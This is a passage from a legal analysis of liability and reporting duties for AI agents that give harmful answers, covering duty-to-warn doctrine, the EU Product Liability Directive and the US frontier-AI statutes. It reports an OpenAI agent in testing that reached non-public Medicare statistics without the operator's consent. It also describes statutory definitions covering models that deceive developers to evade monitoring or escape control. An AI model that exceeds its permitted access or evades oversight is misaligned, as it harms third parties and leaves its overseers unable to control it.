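Only the medicine answers are likely to meet the first condition, because section 10 covers harm to people and property, not a missed refund. A customer who loses money may have other claims. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft statement of English law that considers negligent misstatement as a basis for claims over false chatbot answers. The first condition includes what the supplier reasonably should know, so the supplier cannot avoid the duty by leaving the engineers' findings in a ticket. In Jenks, the claimants relied on a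 national accident database as well as the family's letter. An AI supplier usually has the conversations themselves, which are better evidence than a database.

The second condition is easy to meet for deployers because they are on the supplier's customer list. The deployers' own customers are harder to trace. A pharmacy chain may have an email address for someone who asked about an order, but no contact details for an anonymous visitor to its website.

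The supplier might argue that everyone already knows about the risk, because the chat window carries a notice that AI can make mistakes. Textron similarly argued that Jenks and the racetrack's staff knew that riding on the back was dangerous. The judge replied that section 10 concerns what a reasonable seller would assume, not what the victim actually knew. A parent also would not learn from a general notice about mistakes that this particular agent confuses adult and child doses.

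To meet the third condition, the warning has to contain information people can use. A pharmacy could act on "version 2.1 sometimes gives adult doses for children; turn off medicine questions and contact anyone who asked about a child's dose since 1 March", but not on "we have identified a quality issue".

The fourth condition weighs the risk against the burden of warning people. If one in 200 of the medicine answers puts someone in hospital, two people a month will be hospitalised. Emailing every deployer takes a few hours, and contacting 185 people takes longer, but the burden is still small next to that harm. The same comparison is a reason not to send an urgent warning about every wrong delivery date, because deployers would soon stop reading them.

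The supplier should therefore warn deployers about the system's failures on medicine questions as soon as it confirms the pattern, even if it does not yet know the cause. It should also block those questions and ask deployers to help it reach people who have already received answers to them.

### A service that the supplier can change overnight

Manufacturers dislike the post-sale duty to warn because it has no obvious end. Ross's *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (2003) quotes the two professors who drafted the Restatement calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". According to Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), opponents argue that customers are hard to find when products often change hands. Supporters reply that manufacturers are best placed to warn customers because they are the ones who learn about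 defects after the sale.

The objection is much weaker for an AI agent that runs on its supplier's own servers. The supplier knows which businesses have accounts, can often see the conversations, and can retire an old version so that nobody is still using it in 20 years. The objection is strong again when a deployer runs its own copy of the software, because the supplier may be unable to see or correct the failures.

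The term "post-sale" may not fit an online agent. Unlike the maker of a machine that has left the factory, the supplier of an agent that gives harmful answers in week three is still providing the service and now knows it is dangerous. An injured customer could argue that this is ordinary negligence and that a warning may not be enough, because a reasonable supplier would have blocked the questions that produce those answers. This argument seems strong, but courts developed the post-sale duty for goods and may not adapt it in this way.

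A company that buys an AI supplier may also take on a duty to warn about known failures. In the litigation over General Motors' ignition switches, the judge pointed to evidence that the new GM, formed after the old company's bankruptcy, had "actual knowledge" of the defect when it acquired the old company's assets, according to Wilson Elser. Anyone buying an AI business should therefore review its unresolved issue reports.

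### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*) makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A supplier that knows about a danger and leaves it in place will find it hard to avoid paying for later injuries, although the directive does not require anyone to send a warning.

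The Directive expressly treats software as a product. This includes cloud services, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), but not information, such as an e-book. A supplier might therefore argue that a wrong answer is only information. The injured customer would reply that the agent is the product, and that it malfunctions when it gives dangerous answers. The customer's argument seems better, but courts have not yet decided how to distinguish software from information.

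Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. Someone injured by a wrong dose could claim, but not someone who missed a refund deadline or a retailer that lost sales. Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt*, an article about Austria's bill, also notes that a wrong chatbot answer is not enough by itself for a claim.

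The European Union also considered separate AI liability rules but abandoned the proposal in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Stanciuc reported in October that lawmakers were divided over reviving the proposal (*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

Several firms can be liable for the same injury:

- The supplier is the manufacturer of the agent.
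- The developer may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, the underlying model.
- A deployer that puts its own name on the agent, such as a pharmacy chain that calls it "Ask our pharmacist", may count as a manufacturer as well.

An injured person can seek the full amount from any of them, and they can then argue among themselves about who bears the cost. A contract cannot limit what the injured person recovers.

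### Defects and continuing control

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, what its intended users need, and whether it can keep learning after release.

Courts normally assess a product's safety as of the day it went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, they assess it as of the day that control ends. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. A test that an AI agent passed on launch day therefore does not show whether it was safe in its third week.

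A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update that was necessary for safety. If the hypothetical supplier had installed the week-two update itself, it could not avoid liability by proving that the update caused the failures.

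Under the Directive, however, a product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so a supplier can release version 2.2 without conceding that version 2.1 was unsafe.

### The defence that nobody could have found the defect

Under the development risk defence, the supplier is also not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Showing that its own tests did not find the defect is not enough.

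The invented supplier would probably fail, because a representative test of the same size would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

A v National Blood Authority (2001), an English case under the previous directive, suggests that the defence is narrow. Patients had contracted hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood authorities knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first they could not tell which bags. The judge held that the defence did not apply to a known risk, even if nobody could detect the infection in a particular bag. AI suppliers know that language models sometimes produce false statements that sound confident. On this reasoning, they could not call the risk undiscoverable just because they cannot predict which conversations will contain them.

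The defence might still work for a new kind of failure. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the test as specific to the product and the defect, so general knowledge that AI makes mistakes might not defeat the defence. But the supplier in week two has already discovered the defect. The Directive refers to knowledge at launch "or" during the period of control, so a supplier could argue that ignorance at launch is enough. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would protect a supplier that found a danger and did nothing.

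The defence will vary by country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for some genetically engineered products.

### Which countries have adopted the Directive

The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

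Member states had to put the rules into national law by 9 December, and many were late in preparing. In August, Reed Smith listed Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A week later, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but at least four states had published Acts by then. Austria was still consulting on its bill in November. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

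These delays matter because injured people generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone. If a country is late, they depend on its existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

The Directive does not apply in Great Britain, where it is uncertain whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software that people only download or use online. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation that opened in October 2026, proposes to include AI systems and asks for views on a new rule for cases where the defect is exceptionally hard to prove. The defendant would have to choose between accepting the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, and taking on the burden of disproving it, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026).

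On a claim worth £200,000, the supplier could accept the defect and pay about £100,000, or fight and risk paying the full sum. If the defect were the only issue and legal costs were equal, it should fight only if it thought its chance of winning was better than even. Good test records would improve that chance. None of this is law yet, and the commission expects to report in late 2027.

### What a single failure proves

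A supplier facing its first claim may object that one harmful answer does not show that the agent is defective. This is largely right, since nobody expects perfect answers and one failure in 2 million conversations is consistent with a very safe product. A single failure tells us almost nothing about the agent's failure rate unless we also know how many conversations it has held.

The objection fails in three situations. One is when the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, because the European Union's Directive then presumes that it was defective. An agent that recommends ten times the maximum dose of a painkiller might meet this test, but one that gives a wrong answer about a rare drug interaction probably would not.

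The failure may also be part of a pattern. In Boston Scientific (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator from a group with an abnormal risk of failure could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. A claimant could make a similar argument from the 8,000 harmful answers, although the comparison is imperfect. A court would still have to decide what failure rate the public should accept from a customer-service agent, and it might ask how often human staff make the same mistakes.

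The objection also does not answer a failure-to-warn claim, because Section 10 can apply even if the product was not defective when sold. In Jenks, one family's letter was part of the evidence that Textron knew about the danger. A single serious failure may therefore oblige a supplier to look for others, even if it does not prove a defect.

### How a passed test can help and hurt

A supplier accused of negligence can use a passed test as evidence that it took care. The test must be reasonable, though not perfect, and following industry practice may not be enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner was at fault for not having a working radio, although few tugboats had one. The radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. If deployment simulation becomes cheap, a court could similarly fault a supplier that tested its system only on invented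 questions.

The same test can also show that the supplier foresaw the danger. A company that writes 300 test questions about medicines has considered that its system might answer them wrongly. In Jenks, the judge used the dashboard sticker against Textron because the sticker suggested that the company assumed its customers did not know about the risk.

Test records will usually help the supplier more than the claimant. Anyone can foresee that a chatbot might give bad medical advice, so the claimant hardly needs the records to prove that the risk was foreseeable, but a supplier without them has little other evidence of care. The records help the claimant more when they contain a bad result that the supplier ignored. If 9 of 300 answers about medicines were dangerous and the supplier released the agent unchanged, that test would be the claimant's best evidence.

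In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts look for similar evidence in the AI system itself, using its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care and its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight. Courts have not adopted this framework, and a supplier's test records are more direct evidence of what its staff knew.

Suppliers may also fear that a warning will look like an admission of fault. In American federal courts, someone injured before the warning generally cannot use it to prove negligence or a defect, but can use it for some other purposes. Someone injured afterwards would have a harder case if the warning was clear and reached them.

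### Lawsuits over testing before release

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents filed Raine v OpenAI in a California court that August, and their claims include defective design and failure to warn. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch before a rival Google product. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm and that the company did not intervene.

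OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These are the two sides' positions, not findings by a court. OpenAI had said publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That statement supports the argument that developers should test long conversations, but it does not show that OpenAI's tests were careless or that better tests would have saved him.

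The alleged flags bear more directly on the duty to warn than the alleged week of testing, because they concern what OpenAI's systems recorded during the conversations rather than what the company could have known at launch. A court might have to decide whether a company knows something that its software has recorded but no employee has read. Section 10 makes the claimants' case easier because they only have to show that the company reasonably should have known.

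In Garcia v Character Technologies, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's death. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Judges assume at that stage that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling contains no finding about how the company tested its app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The decision helps claimants who argue that an AI app is a product, but it sets no standard for how much testing is enough.

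### What test records claimants can obtain

American claimants have the widest access to documents. Before trial, each side can demand any unprivileged documents that are relevant and proportionate to the dispute. These could include the test plan, the transcripts, the grader's instructions, the failed runs and the engineers' messages about whether to release the agent. In larger English cases, a party may also have to disclose documents that damage its own position.

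Many EU countries have traditionally allowed much less disclosure. Under Article 9 of the Directive, a claimant who has sued and shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, orders under the German draft could cover testing materials, product monitoring data and even documents that the defendant must compile from information it holds. The hypothetical supplier might have to create a table of its failures by subject.

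If a defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The Directive covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so courts will have to decide what happens when a supplier has already deleted its logs. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

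A&O Shearman reports that Germany's final Act also allows courts to order third parties to disclose evidence. Someone who sues a pharmacy chain could therefore seek records from the agent's supplier or the model's developer. A third party may refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal creates no presumption of a defect. For especially sensitive material, a court can appoint an independent expert and at first let only the other side's lawyers see the evidence.

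A German consumer association wanted people to have a right to evidence before they sue. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for one, according to the Bundestag's summary of a hearing, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). He expected defendants to show their evidence early to discourage hopeless claims. That incentive would apply to a supplier with a clean record but not to one with 8,000 harmful answers in its logs.

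### What legal privilege protects

Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain confidential communications with its lawyers and documents prepared for litigation, but it does not protect the underlying facts. In Upjohn v United States (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company could keep its employees' communications with its lawyers confidential, but the employees could still have to testify about what they knew. If an engineer emails a lawyer a list of harmful answers, the original list does not become privileged.

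In England, a document prepared for litigation is privileged only if litigation was its dominant purpose. In Waugh v British Railways Board (1980), the House of Lords ordered the railway to disclose an internal report on a fatal train collision. The railway had prepared the report partly to prevent further accidents and partly for its lawyers, so the legal purpose was not dominant. American courts apply a similar test. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

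Ordinary tests before release will rarely qualify for privilege, because a supplier runs them to decide whether its agent is ready. In the United States and England, a lawyer's advice in week two on whether the supplier must warn its customers would normally be privileged, but the engineers' ticket and their routine count of failures would not. Reed Smith point out that privilege in many EU countries often does not cover in-house lawyers, so the advice may be open to disclosure there if it came from the supplier's own legal department.

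## Reports to regulators and the public

A claimant usually has to sue before a court will order a supplier to hand over its test records. Regulators can get some of this information without a lawsuit because recent statutes require certain AI companies to file or publish evaluation results and report certain failures. These statutes cover few companies, and the American ones concern much larger dangers than, for example, a wrong dose of medicine.

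The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to what they are for and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It also has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A voluntary code of practice gives these developers detailed guidance on how to comply (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

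In the United States, three states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Incident reporting in Illinois also starts on 1 January 2027, according to a brief by the technology vendor Carahsoft. As of December 2026, California's is therefore the only one of the three laws that a company can violate.

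The state laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Law | Who it covers | Evaluation results due before release | Later event that triggers a report or update | Deadline | Who receives it | What the company may withhold | Maximum penalty |
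|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Providers of AI for listed uses or in regulated products | Accuracy and robustness, in the instructions for use; test reports in a technical file | Serious incident; reason to think the system breaches the Act | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruption; breaches immediately | National authority; deployers, for breaches | Little from the authority, which must protect trade secrets | €15 million or 3% of world turnover |
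| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Under the Code, a model report with evaluation results | Serious incident; grounds to believe the case for release no longer holds | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days for incidents; "reasonable" time for updates | The EU's AI Office | Almost nothing from the AI Office; the public may get a summary | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, for breaching the Act |
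| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; fuller duties for large ones | Large developers: public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Critical safety incident; release of a substantially modified model | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; modified model: by release | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority; the public, for model reports | Trade secrets and security details in published documents | $1 million per violation |
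| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; modified model: by release | Office in the Department of Financial Services; otherwise as in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (incident reports from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form | As in California | As in New York | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; otherwise as in California | As in California | As in New York |

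The general penalties in the three states apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, but California law sets no fine for failing to do so. In the EU, the fine is the higher of the two amounts, except that small firms that breach the high-risk rules face the lower one.

### What developers must publish before release

When a large frontier developer in California releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A smaller frontier developer only has to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the reports required by California and New York as identical.

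The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer can therefore comply without publishing how often its model gives wrong medical advice.

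Even for catastrophic risks, the developer has to give the public only a summary. The statute does not require the developer to reveal how many tests it ran or under what conditions, so readers may be unable to calculate an upper bound like the 0.1% in the invented case. The developer may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

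The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. It will see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has substantially complied with its safety and transparency duties. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm note, lists this audit among the main differences from the California and New York laws. But the auditor examines compliance and does not have to rerun the developer's tests, so a developer could receive an entirely favourable audit even if its tests were poor predictors of how the system behaves in production.

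All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest assessment that later proves wrong is therefore probably lawful, but a developer that repeats it after learning of the error would struggle to claim good faith. It is less clear whether leaving the old assessment on a website counts as repeating it.

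In the EU, developers that follow the Code of Practice give the European Commission's AI Office far more information than the American public gets. Their model reports explain how they evaluated the model, what they found and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Customers and insurers have no right to see the full reports.

### Incident triggers and evidence triggers

After releasing an AI system, a company may have to make a further report for either of two reasons. An incident trigger applies when something harmful has happened or nearly happened. An evidence trigger applies when the company learns that an earlier safety assessment was wrong, even if nobody has been harmed.

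Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small vending-machine business in the company's offices. Claude did badly at first and much better after Anthropic improved the system. When the same system ran a machine at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, so an incident rule would not require a report, but anyone who had relied on the good results from Anthropic's offices would want to know about the losses.

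An evidence trigger can also take effect sooner. The agent in the invented case gives about 270 harmful answers on its first day, of which about 13 concern medicines. If one in 200 of the answers about medicines puts someone in hospital, there is a 94% chance that the first day will pass without a hospital admission. A supplier that graded all of that day's conversations could find a failure rate of 0.4%, four times the upper bound from its test. This would prove its assessment wrong about two weeks before it should expect the first injury.

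An incident trigger can also apply when the supplier's assessment was sound. Suppose the agent gives one dangerous answer in 2 million conversations and the customer who receives it ends up in hospital. That would meet the trigger, even though the supplier's 3,000 clean tests could not have ruled out a failure that rare.

A duty to report injuries is easier to enforce than a duty to report mistaken safety evaluations, because injuries are easier to recognise. People can disagree about whether a grader was too strict or whether a difference between evaluation and production results is large enough to matter. But a regulator that hears only about injuries cannot act on a known failure before it hurts someone.

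### Which laws contain an evidence trigger

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the clearest rule on when new evidence requires a developer to update its safety reporting. A developer that signs the Code agrees to update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Those grounds can include a serious incident, a near miss, or signs that the original evaluations did not reflect real use. The developer must then revise its assessment and give the AI Office the updated report. For its most capable models, it must generally provide an update at least every six months, even without new evidence.

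This commitment covers only systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control, and the Code is voluntary. The Act itself requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date, but they have to share it only if the AI Office asks.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems will come close to an evidence trigger when they start to apply. A provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must correct it immediately and inform deployers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must inform the authorities, even if nobody has been hurt. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its level of accuracy, so proof that the system falls well below that level in production could be enough to trigger this duty.

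The American laws contain no general duty to correct a published assessment. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, but not when new evidence emerges about an existing one. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, with "written updates, as appropriate". Those updates might include corrections, but only to assessments of the company's own use of its models.

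The states' definition of a critical safety incident also includes one kind that does not require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception might reveal that earlier tests were wrong, but a harmless error in the tests does not itself trigger the duty. The other three kinds all require harm: a catastrophic risk materialises; someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a person is killed or injured; or the developer loses control of the model and a person is killed or injured.

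Each state requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to follow that framework. Illinois's requirement starts only in 2028. The laws do not require a developer to promise in its framework that it will revise an assessment whenever production data contradicts it, but a developer that makes this promise and breaks it could be fined.

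### What the invented supplier must report

If the supplier in the hypothetical case sells its agent in the EU and the three American states, almost none of these rules would apply to it.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI | Yes | It covers chatbots of any size or risk level | The exception for cases where this is obvious |
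| EU incident reports for high-risk systems | No | Ordinary customer service is not a listed use, and the duty has not started | Selling the agent for a listed use after the duty starts |
| EU duties of general-purpose model developers | No | Another company trained the model | Training a general-purpose model, or retraining one very heavily |
| California, New York and Illinois incident reports | No | The supplier has not trained a frontier model, and the harm is too small | Training a frontier model and having a critical safety incident |

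Even with revenue of $2 billion, the supplier would not be a frontier developer if it merely built an agent on somebody else's model. Light retraining probably would not change this. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The Illinois General Assembly worded its definition slightly differently, which leaves a little more room for argument.

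Even if the supplier had trained a frontier model, it would not have to report the 8,000 harmful answers in any of the three states. Two hospital admissions a month are far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A wrong dose given by mistake is also unlikely to count as loss of control, or as any of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk.

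The threshold is much lower in the EU. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to one person's health. Prioritising calls to the fire service is a listed use under the Act. From December 2027, if the supplier sold a version of its agent for that use and a mistake left a caller seriously injured, it would have to notify the national authority within 15 days. Injuries caused by AI medical devices fall under the EU's existing medical device rules instead.

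The company that trained the underlying model may already have to report the failures, even though the supplier does not. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and on a plain reading this could include a hospital admission caused by an agent built on the model. But the Act does not require the supplier to tell the developer about the failures, so whether the developer knows enough to report them may depend on their contract.

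Other laws may apply depending on what an answer contains. If the agent reveals one customer's personal data to another, EU data protection law usually requires the business responsible for the data to notify the authority within 72 hours. Giving a customer the wrong refund deadline does not require such a report. In the original case, the supplier therefore has no duty under these AI laws to tell a regulator about the agent's failure rate, however clearly its engineers have measured it. The supplier's duties to warn people and notify its insurer do not depend on these laws.

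The supplier's customers would also learn little from the state incident reports, which are exempt from public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. An insurer deciding whether to cover a business that uses a model could not look up whether the developer had reported an incident involving that model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the agencies do not have to review those reports.

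Employees of a frontier developer that fails to report an incident have some protection if they come forward. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general about a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The hypothetical supplier's engineers would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

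### Information for firms further down the chain

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give documentation directly to suppliers that build systems on those models. The documentation must enable a supplier to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own legal duties. It must include the tasks the model can perform, its acceptable uses, the technical means of integrating it and information about its training data.

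Developers must include evaluation results in the documentation they keep for the AI Office, but the list of what suppliers must receive does not include them. A supplier could reasonably argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without knowing how the model performed in tests. The developer could reply that a written description of the limitations is enough. The Code helps the supplier somewhat, because developers that sign it agree to answer suppliers' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

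The developer must keep its documentation current and make it available, but it does not clearly have to alert every supplier when something changes. If an update causes the model to produce wrong doses, the hypothetical supplier might discover this from its own logs before it checks for new documentation. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

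Providers of high-risk systems will also have to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the accuracy and robustness that testing established and that deployers can expect, as well as known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them or create risks. If the customer-service agent were high-risk, its instructions would have to give its accuracy, explain that this was measured on invented conversations about shopping, and warn that nobody had tested questions about medicines. Stating only that the agent "passed safety testing" would not be enough. Deployers will have to monitor high-risk systems and inform the provider if they find a serious incident or have reason to think a system is dangerous.

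Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this arrangement suits AI agents. They argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company has a clearly separate role. An agent can behave differently in each deployer's environment, so the developer may know about the model while only the deployer knows which tools and records the agent can reach. In their view, agents widen the existing information gaps between these companies, and disclosure duties do not fully solve the problem of divided responsibility.

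The American state laws contain no comparable duty to inform suppliers. A business in California that builds an agent on a frontier model can read the developer's public report, but it has to rely on its contract for anything more.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) provides most of the dates.

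| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access to the statistics | 0 |
| August | OpenAI learns of it while reviewing training incidents | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a publicly available address to notify the government | 84 |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach | About 100 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary inquiry | 110 |

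OpenAI says the agent did not gain access to personal health records or sensitive data. Kwon told the inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages, reports delays in Canberra as well as at the company.

According to OpenAI, this happened during an evaluation of an unreleased model. The agent was not in production, so the case is not an evaluation gap in the usual sense. The company's account makes the line between evaluation and training less clear, because OpenAI found the breach in a review of training incidents and has promised more monitoring during training. The distinction made little difference to the Australian government, because the test reached a real public service whose operator had not agreed to take part.

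None of the four regimes clearly required OpenAI to notify Australia. California's SB 53 was already in force, and its exclusion for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception. But the published accounts don't describe any deaths, injuries, or damage close to $1 billion, or the agent deceiving OpenAI to escape its monitoring. The agent's conduct may resemble a cyberattack, which is included in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was much too small to qualify.

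California's closest duty may be the regular summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, if testing an unreleased model counts as internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about models they use internally. Any summary would have gone confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies but does not mention foreign governments.

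The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. In Europe, the AI Act excludes most testing before a model goes on the market. The Code asks developers to track serious incidents throughout a model's life. These can include serious cybersecurity breaches, so the AI Office might have expected a report. It is doubtful whether the Code covers an incident involving an unreleased model and a website in Australia.

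Australia had no general law requiring companies to report AI incidents. Its data-breach law applies mainly to organisations that hold personal information, and OpenAI says the agent did not reach any personal health records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government is considering whether to require companies to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and whether the breach broke existing law. On the public evidence, OpenAI's email of 10 September appears to have been voluntary.

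The American deadlines still give a way to judge the delay. If the 15-day limit in SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have been late unless it discovered the breach on or after 26 August. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a limit of 72 hours from the point when a developer could reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so under that Act OpenAI would have been late whatever day in August it learned the facts. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, treats this shorter deadline as one of the notable differences from California's law.

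Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the affected organisations, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The state laws already allow developers to report with partial information. A first report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the event involved internal use. The developer can amend the report when it learns more.

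It also matters whether anyone else could have discovered the breach. Kwon agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might never have found it without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

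A reporting deadline would not have made OpenAI look for the breach sooner. Each of the state deadlines starts when a developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one, so the roughly two months before OpenAI checked its records would not have counted toward the deadline. Checking records is also expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. A company that never does such a review may not discover the incidents it would have to report.

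## What insurers themselves must disclose

An insurer may find failures that neither the supplier nor a regulator has looked for, because it can test an agent before offering cover and receives claims from many businesses that use the same model. Others have few rights to this information, and those rights depend on what the insurer was doing when it obtained it.

| Insurer's role | Who can demand information | Under what rule | Main limit |
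|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of cover | Applicant or policyholder | Good faith; regulators' conduct rules; renewal-notice laws in some American states | Weak remedies in England |
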